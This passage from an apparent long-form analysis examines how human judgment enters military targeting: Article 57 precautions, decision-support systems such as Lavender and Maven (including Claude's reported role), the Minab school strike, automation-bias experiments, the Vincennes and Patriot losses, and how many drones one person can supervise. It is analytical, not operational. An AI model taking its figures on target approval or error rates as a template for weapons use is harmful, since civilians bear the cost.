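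Chapa's restriction is only a rough guide. Necessity applies to each attack, so a weapon bought for the Pacific could be the least harmful choice in Africa if, for example, it carried a smaller warhead. And an attack in a war with China could still be unnecessary if a person could safely guide the weapon. The restriction may be worthwhile anyway, since commanders tend to use what they have, and a rule about regions is easier to enforce than one that requires them to compare weapons before every strike.

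### What the law requires of those who plan an attack

The main legal rules on precautions in attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Jensen, an American law professor, considers these rules binding on all states as customary law.

Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in their operations. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

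These duties extend beyond the person who fires to the staff who set a drone's search area and target list. When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland complained that the wording might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted a single rule that also covered close combat. The law supports Deveraux to the extent that it requires people to exercise judgment during planning.

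But even after planning an attack, attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, explains that the parties must take account of changes on the ground and cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm.

Nobody can cancel or suspend an attack when the weapon is a shell already in flight. Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled once they have begun, and that the duty to do so then applies only until launch. He quotes a remark by Horowitz and Scharre that people have used weapons without a perfect live view of the target since at least the catapult. But he also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. He therefore requires more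 of a weapon that searches for targets than of a shell, though he does not require a person to make the decision to cancel or suspend.

The words "becomes apparent" could leave a large loophole. On a narrow reading, a commander who launched a drone with no data link would never have to cancel the attack, because nothing would become apparent to him after launch. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets should close most of this loophole, but only if that duty covers the choice to use a weapon that sends back no information.

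### Whether one launch can cover a long search

Whether a commander can exercise judgment before launch depends largely on what counts as one attack. If a launch and five hours of searching make up a single attack, one decision might cover everything the drone destroys. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has authorised a series of attacks without verifying any particular target. Article 57 does not say how long one attack may last or how wide an area it may cover. Roff and Moyes note that Article 36, a British campaign group named after another provision of the protocol, wants human control "over individual attacks", while others have used the idea differently.

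The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the law as requiring people to make context-specific judgments when they plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control is stricter, saying that a commander should have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack. A weapon's long search over unwatched ground would clearly fail this test, but so would much ordinary artillery fire.

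Jensen argues that the law does not require human judgment, because it prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but is not an end in itself. Greece and Germany, by contrast, hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets.

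Jensen and Deveraux would both permit a weapon to choose its targets after launch, but for different reasons. Deveraux thinks a person's judgment before launch is enough, while Jensen thinks software may lawfully make the later judgment if it is good enough, and he leaves open whether it will be. If it is not, his argument cannot justify a long search, and whether one is justified depends on how much the commander could know before launch.

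McFarland takes a position between these camps. He finds that the law does not explicitly require any particular kind of human intervention, but it places its duties on people, who must remain able to meet them. They therefore need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough power to adjust what the weapon does as circumstances change. He recognises that states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer and mines that nobody watches, so he treats control as a matter of managing risk, including the risk of a "runaway failure" in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene.

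Under this approach, no fixed number of hours separates lawful searches from unlawful ones. A long search of empty ocean might be acceptable even if a short search of a town is not. This fits the precedents better than either extreme because it explains why a navy could leave a CAPTOR on the seabed while Pentagon leaders resisted a munition that roamed over land. But McFarland sets no level of acceptable risk, so two commanders could apply the approach in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

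Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, lawyers who see no need for a human decision, still argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that commanders need a way to override an autonomous system. They write that no responsible commander wants a weapon they cannot at least turn off. Overriding it requires a working link, which jamming may cut. According to Deveraux, if a weapon cannot finish its mission within the set limits, US policy requires it to get new instructions, or else return or destroy itself. This rule limits how long a mistake can continue, but the weapon can still attack the wrong target within those limits.

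### When an early judgment is enough

Judgment before launch is most likely to be adequate when the weapon will act soon, within a small area where little changes, and against targets that don't resemble anything civilian. A short flight leaves little time for civilians to arrive, and a small area lets planners examine most of what is there. Some of these conditions can compensate for others that are missing, as when Ukraine's drones lost their signal but were heading for parked aircraft. The CAPTOR mine waited far longer than any drone can fly, but its target, a submarine, was very distinctive.

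To be suitable for advance approval, a target must be distinctive and unlikely to have civilians beside it. An air-defence radar on a remote hill is a good candidate. But if the enemy can drive the radar into a town during the search, the commander's estimate of civilian harm may be wrong by the time the drone arrives.

Deveraux proposes several future missions that meet these conditions to very different degrees. In one, drones would attack only tracked or armoured vehicles, which few civilians drive, inside a marked area. In another, they would look for tents with heavy radio emissions, a description meant to identify command posts but one that might also fit a field hospital. In a third, they would watch an enemy supply route and attack any group of three or more vehicles. The three vehicles at Uruzgan would have triggered an attack under that rule, and nobody would have been watching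 for signs that the passengers were civilians.

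## Approving targets that a machine proposes

An attack depends on several judgments: whether an object is there, what it is, who is near it and whether it is worth destroying. Roughly speaking, a decision-support system reports a target, such as a group of three vehicles, and an officer decides whether to strike. This keeps a human in the loop and sounds less dangerous than a rule to attack any such group. But the officer may make only the last judgment, perhaps minutes before the missile lands. Someone else may have decided years earlier what the object is, or a program may have decided it that morning. As in the raid on Abbottabad, each of these decisions has its own judgment gap, and some can be very wide even though a person approves every strike.

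### From raw data to an approval

Suppose an imaginary system proposes that an officer bomb a truck parked in a yard outside a town.

The system starts with data such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and older intelligence files. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American program, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The software exists because no officer could read all of that, but the officer also can't tell what is missing from the data. If a yard holds a market on Thursdays and no drone has flown over it on a Thursday, the officer won't learn about the market from the data. The officer may also not learn that the yard's "depot" label comes from an eight-year-old file.

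Detection software then compares the truck with examples from its training and gives it a score, say 0.87, for being a military vehicle. When the possible target is a person, the software might base the score on phone contacts or changes of address instead. Somebody has set a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and the system reports everything above it. The officer sees the truck but not the dozens of similar civilian trucks that scored 0.79. Seeing those scores would have shown the officer that the software can barely distinguish this truck from civilian ones.

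Next the system ranks its detections, for example by military value and by which aircraft can reach them. The officer sees only the resulting ranking, which can place misidentified objects above correctly identified ones. If the software mistakes a water tanker for a missile transporter, the tanker rises to the top of the list because missile transporters are valuable, while a correctly identified supply truck stays near the bottom.

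The screen shows the truck as a symbol on a map, with a cropped image, a short description and a choice of weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow and gives a commander options. This is convenient, but the display may omit the word "possibly" from an analyst's note that said "possibly military", and a cropped image lacks the kind of evidence that saved the children at the culvert.

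Finally, a person approves or rejects the proposal. In Maven, an officer reviews a recommendation and either authorises the strike or forwards it for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity. A second approval is a much weaker check if it relies on the same image as the first. The second officer may believe that the software and a colleague confirmed the target independently, when both relied on that image.

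Like a Reaper crew, this officer gives approval shortly before the strike and can refuse, but the officer is much less able to see a reason to refuse.

### How false alarms survive review

If military targets are rare, even an accurate detector can produce a list that is mostly wrong, as with the fishing boats that Chapa left for people to sort out. Human review improves the list, but less than one might expect.

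Suppose an area holds 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. A detector catches 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones. On average it proposes 9.5 correct targets and 10 false ones, so 51 per cent of its proposals are false. Officers then review every proposal and reject half of the false ones but none of the correct ones. They approve 9.5 correct targets and 5 false ones on average, so 34 per cent of the approved targets are still civilian vehicles.

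Let *M* and *C* be the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, *h* the share of military vehicles that the detector catches, *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, and *r* the share of false alarms that reviewers reject. If reviewers never reject a military vehicle, the share of approved targets that are civilian is *Cf*(1 − *r*) / [*Cf*(1 − *r*) + *Mh*]. The table applies this formula with the same detector throughout.

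| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | False alarms that reviewers reject | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | None | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,000 | Half | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,000 | Nine in ten | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | Half | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | Half | 0.95 | 5 | 84% |

The last two rows differ only in the number of military vehicles; the detector and the reviewers perform equally well in both. An army that destroys the enemy's vehicles therefore makes its own target list less reliable. Officers who remember that 95 of their last 100 approvals were correct may still trust the system when most of its proposals are wrong.

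To bring the share of wrong approvals down to 5 per cent in the original area, reviewers would have to reject 95 per cent of the false alarms. Whether they can do this depends partly on how readily people defer to machines, which experiments have tested, and partly on the information they have. If a farm truck looks military in the only available image, it will probably look military to the reviewer too. A reviewer who sends a drone to look from another angle has a much better chance of finding the mistake than one who studies the same image for longer.

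The numbers are invented, count vehicles rather than deaths, and don't show how well people would have done without the software. Suppose human analysts working alone found 70 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the civilian ones. They would propose 7 correct targets and 20 false ones, so 74 per cent of their list would be wrong. The detector would be an improvement on the analysts, but still a poor basis for a quick approval.

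### Lavender

The best-known allegations about such a system concern Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, is based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender that marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. According to +972, the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

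The officers said that the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, to make sure the person was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Nover gives the reported error rate as 10 per cent in *Israel's lethal AI*.

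If that rate held for the whole list, the software had marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the list in about 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman the software had marked, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

According to The Conversation's summary of the report, +972 described a second program, Where's Daddy?, which tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. If an officer approved a name before that alert, the officer would have judged, however briefly, whether the man was a target, but could not have taken account of who would be in the house at the time of the attack.

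The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying in a statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In the full statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said the database was not a list of people whom the army could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Four days after the investigation appeared, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

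Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and that it combines intelligence about individuals. They disagree about whether it identifies militants and about how carefully people checked the results. The second disagreement is more important, because a simple database could be as dangerous as a neural network if officers accepted its entries after 20 seconds. Even a neural network might do little harm if analysts investigated each name from the beginning.

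The military's account of the checking cites its directives, while the officers' account describes what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. Soldiers under pressure can break rules, so the directives do not refute the officers. But six anonymous witnesses cannot show how common the practice was across the army. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems, but says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The military could help its case by publishing how many of the people in the database its analysts examined and cleared.

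### Maven and the language model inside it

Maven began nearly a decade ago as a project to bring AI into the Pentagon's work, and became widely known in 2018 when Google employees protested their company's part in it. It is now central to American targeting. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

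A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because staff prepared many targets beforehand and different people worked on them at the same time. A more useful figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists, including assessing how each target fits the aims of the operation, from hours to several minutes. In some cases, those hours may have gone on copying coordinates between programs, which can be cut without loss, but in others an analyst may have used them to look at a site long enough to notice something odd.

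Much of what Maven does is put maps, reports and orders in one place. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that it "is not best conceived as an 'AI targeting system'" and that commentators have paid too much attention to the technology and too little to the organisation around it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise finds the scale and pace of the strikes on Iran newer than the use of AI in targeting. But speed can widen the judgment gap, because approvers who have no time to recheck what a building is rely on whoever last identified it.

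The newest part of Maven is a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary text. Until 2026 this was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. News reports differ on what it did in Iran:

- Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".
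- Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, "powered by" Claude, suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.
- Vision of Humanity gives it a smaller role, translating intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts.
- Forecast International considers it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American target selection, though a mistake with some basis in fact.

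These reports may all be accurate. Knowing that Maven ranked targets is not enough to tell which of its components ranked them, and "target identification" could mean anything from finding a launcher in an image to summarising a file about one. The public evidence supports the claim that Claude was part of the process, but not the claim that it chose what to bomb.

Even a program that only summarises can affect a decision. An intelligence report might describe a compound as "formerly used by a naval unit, current use unconfirmed". If the summary shortens this to "naval compound", the officer reading it has no reason to check who uses the compound now. A human assistant in a hurry might leave out the same detail, but an officer who knows the assistant can ask what the original report contained. Given hundreds of fluent summaries from a program, the officer may see no reason to open any of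 the originals.

Anthropic had refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the attack on Iran, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute has little bearing on the judgment gap in Maven, because an officer approves each Maven strike. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply to such a strike, even if the officer knew little about the target.

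### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

No official American account has established that AI played any part in the strike. The Pentagon has not published its investigation or formally accepted responsibility. By March 11, a preliminary review had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026), and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. In October the investigation was nearly complete, but advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections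 at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

The information about AI's role comes from unnamed officials involved in that investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for its article in the Los Angeles Times. They said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

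The original mistake predated the war, and AI did not cause it. Years earlier, people had correctly identified the site as military. The school opened in 2016, and by about 2017 walls separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff therefore entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day of the war.

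Reports of what the targeting staff could see are not quite consistent. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that the staff had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the school, which was already visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported or too coarse, or the staff saw a building inside a known military site and did not ask what it was.

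A more important disagreement concerns warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources instead described people who trusted software to warn them. The two accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven or reached different people. They call for different remedies, however, because better error detection would help staff who were waiting for a warning but not a commander who had already decided to ignore one.

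No official finding connects Claude, or any other language model, to the choice of the school. Central Command used Claude during the same campaign, but that doesn't show that anyone used it on this target.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US strike on a school in Minab was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective, and that this "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact (Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

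Minab shows that a judgment gap can be wide even when the approval is recent. People approved the attack on Iran and its list of targets in February 2026, but the last effective judgment about what the building in Minab was dated from before it became a school. The missiles' flight time added little to that gap. Anyone who had opened a recent satellite image of the site could have seen a playground, whereas planners of the 1998 Khost strike had no means of seeing who was in the camp when the Tomahawks arrived.

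People could have closed this gap with or without Maven. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and their reviews became routine, though not compulsory. Hegseth later cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources were not sure that a review would have caught the mistake, but the teams' work included mapping the civilians around a target.

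### What such systems could do better

Cases like Minab give supporters of decision-support systems a good argument. In 2019 an analyst noted changes to the site, but the military lost the information because it was in the wrong database. Software that read both databases could have shown the note to everyone who handled the target. It could also check the latest images of each site and flag any that had gained a playground. Programs are much better than people at repeating such checks a thousand times in a few days.

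After the strike, Palantir added something like this to Maven, a function that goes back over the intelligence for a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. According to Bloomberg's article in the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the account comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures for how many mistakes the function finds or misses, or how many sound targets it wrongly questions.

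The other argument for these systems is that they save time, which people could spend on hard cases. In the area with 1,010 vehicles, analysts who needed five minutes for each would take 84 hours to examine them all, but only about an hour and 40 minutes to examine the detector's 19 or 20 proposals. If they still used the full 84 hours, they could spend more than four hours on each proposal, which is enough time to send a drone, watch who came and went, and ask a second analyst to argue that the vehicle was civilian. They might well then reject nine in ten of the false alarms, and the finished list would be better than the software or the analysts could have produced alone.

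The reported cases suggest that armed forces have used much of the saved time to attack more targets. CSIS's tenfold increase measures how many targets the United States could strike, not how many it identified correctly. In Gaza, if +972's sources are right, the software produced names so quickly that an officer gave each one 20 seconds. Neither case proves that the software made targeting less accurate, because nobody has published comparable error rates for the same staff working without it.

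An armed force could measure this before a war by giving two groups of analysts the same old intelligence files, including some for sites that later proved to be civilian, and letting only one group use the software. Each group would work once under peacetime deadlines and once at the pace of the first day in Iran, with different files each time. The results would show how many civilian sites each group approved and whether the software still helped when analysts had only minutes per file.

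## How well people supervise automated targeting

Reviewers who readily defer to a program are less likely to catch its mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck that software has labelled military. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission.

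People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for when people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment even though the machine is more reliable. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school. Too much trust and too little can both exist in the same armed force, and correcting one may make the other worse.

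### Volunteers who received bad advice

The largest experiment on the subject used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten timed rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden. In most rounds they answered and then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

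People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Among those advised by the algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may trust it without knowing its limits.

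But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser.

The volunteers in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, were better at their task and deferred more. They saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded everyone that a mistake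 could kill children.

In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, participants reversed their identification 67.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Even when the disagreement came from a plain machine through a text box, people changed their answer 65 per cent of the time.

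The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but also that it was programmed to process imagery. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Those who gave in had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 on a scale of 100, against 66 for those who held firm). Deferring under those conditions is less foolish than it looks from the headline numbers. But an officer looking at a blurred image of a truck may also have no way to tell how good the software is on that day and in that place.

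### Cadets and soldiers

More recent experiments with military participants had different results. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

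The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. The percentage for cadets is based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 rounds with AI advice that one would expect from 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. A cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice, even if the algorithm gave the same answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

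A much larger study found that serving military personnel distrusted a decision-support system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

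This result should make people slower to assume that soldiers simply obey software, though Shereshevsky warns that it comes from a single study with clear limitations. The study compares trust in two sources but doesn't show how often either led to a wrong decision, so soldiers could be approving too many strikes from both. It also doesn't refute the officers who told +972 about 20-second approvals in Gaza, because answering a survey is different from working through a list of names during an intense bombing campaign.

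In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia showed 81 officer cadets filmed scenes of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Each cadet controlled a simulated remote gun with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports that the labels made no significant difference.

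The software's labels did not noticeably mislead the cadets when wrong or help them when correct. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. They shot people they should have spared, and correctly labeling the camera did not reliably stop them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets also knew beforehand that labels might be wrong, so they may have ignored them all. A longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

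People seem to resist a machine's moral advice more openly than its labels. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant advised by a robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of the participants' choices, because people may defer to a machine without noticing.

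### How well volunteers stand in for crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Resnick Samotin undermines this assumption, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But cadets are not experienced crews, and the West Point students volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

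Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it would be in a system an armed force had decided to buy. In the aircraft task, half of the recommendations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may therefore be worse at catching the next bad one than a volunteer who has seen ten of mixed quality.

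Simulations also test people alone at a screen, without colleagues who might catch a mistake or reinforce it. People caught mistakes by talking to each other at the culvert and in Captain Andy's firefight, but a group reinforced a mistake at both Uruzgan and Kabul. The experiments are good evidence that military people do not all defer to machines, and that the wording and detail of advice affect how they treat it, but they can't establish a strike cell's error rate.

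### The *Vincennes*, 1988

Actual crews have made both kinds of mistake. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code of the kind airliners use. In the last minutes before the launch, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

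Fogarty attributed the false reports largely to stress and to what he called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. One operator had reported a military identification code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. After that report, others took the rest of the data as signs of an attack. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what people told him.

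Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and code correctly but left the identification to the crew. They misread the system more than they distrusted it, and their mistake began with a misleading signal that they believed. Kahn and colleagues go further than the investigation when they present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The case still shows that accurate data and a person in the loop are not enough to prevent a disaster. Software that checked the reported descent against the recorded altitude might have saved 290 lives.

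### The Patriot losses, 2003

The Patriot crews who shot down the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 in Iraq made the opposite mistake by accepting wrong classifications. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in March 2003 and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile on April 2.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew of the battery that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They asked the aircraft for an electronic identification and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace to check against. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad, and the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The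 inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. Suppose every sortie passed one battery and the software mistook just one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. As with the rare military truck, false alarms would make up a large share because real targets are rare, and operators would have only a minute to recognize them.

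Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated aid and continued because crews normally relied on the automatic settings. The operators had been taught to trust the system and lacked the means to check it, so it would be unfair to call their reliance simply a bias. A crew that had distrusted every alarm might have let a real missile through.

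### One person and many drones

A supervisor of several weapons has a further problem, which is finding time to look at each one. In the early 2000s the roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, among others, developed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. They called this number *fan-out*:

number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with it. Suppose a drone can search safely for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of a person's attention. While the first drone works unattended, the person can attend to nine others, for a total of 270/30 + 1 = 10 drones. Each drone gets 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, which leaves the supervisor no time to rest.

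| Neglect time | Interaction time | Drones one person can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| 270 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 270 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 |
| 270 seconds | 120 seconds | 3 |

In a busy town, the scene changes faster, so a drone might need a look every minute or so. If the neglect time falls to 60 seconds, one person can supervise only three drones. A commander who still assigns ten leaves each one alone for 270 seconds at a time, 210 seconds longer than is safe. The last row shows what happens if a target takes two minutes to judge instead of 30 seconds, which leaves the supervisor less time for the other drones.

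The formula also assumes that drones need the supervisor one at a time. If all ten find a possible target at once, the supervisor reaches the last one after 270 seconds. If each target needs a decision within a minute, the supervisor can finish only two. Depending on their programming, the other eight drones either hold their fire and perhaps lose their targets, or attack without review. The difference between waiting for approval and firing unless stopped therefore matters even more for a swarm than for a pilot with five loyal wingmen.

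Such collisions can be common. Suppose each of the ten drones needs help at random, on average once every 270 seconds of unattended work. While the supervisor spends 30 seconds helping one, the chance that at least one of the other nine will need help is 1 − e^(−9 × 30/270), or 63 per cent. With five drones, it is 36 per cent. Later versions of the formula therefore add waiting time to interaction time. An average wait of 30 seconds would cut the number of drones one supervisor can handle from ten to five.

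Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the time a person needs to switch attention from one street to another. Someone returning to a drone after four and a half minutes has to work out again who was in the courtyard and which car had just arrived. The Reaper crews who noticed that something was wrong had often been watching one place continuously.

### Whether unused judgment decays

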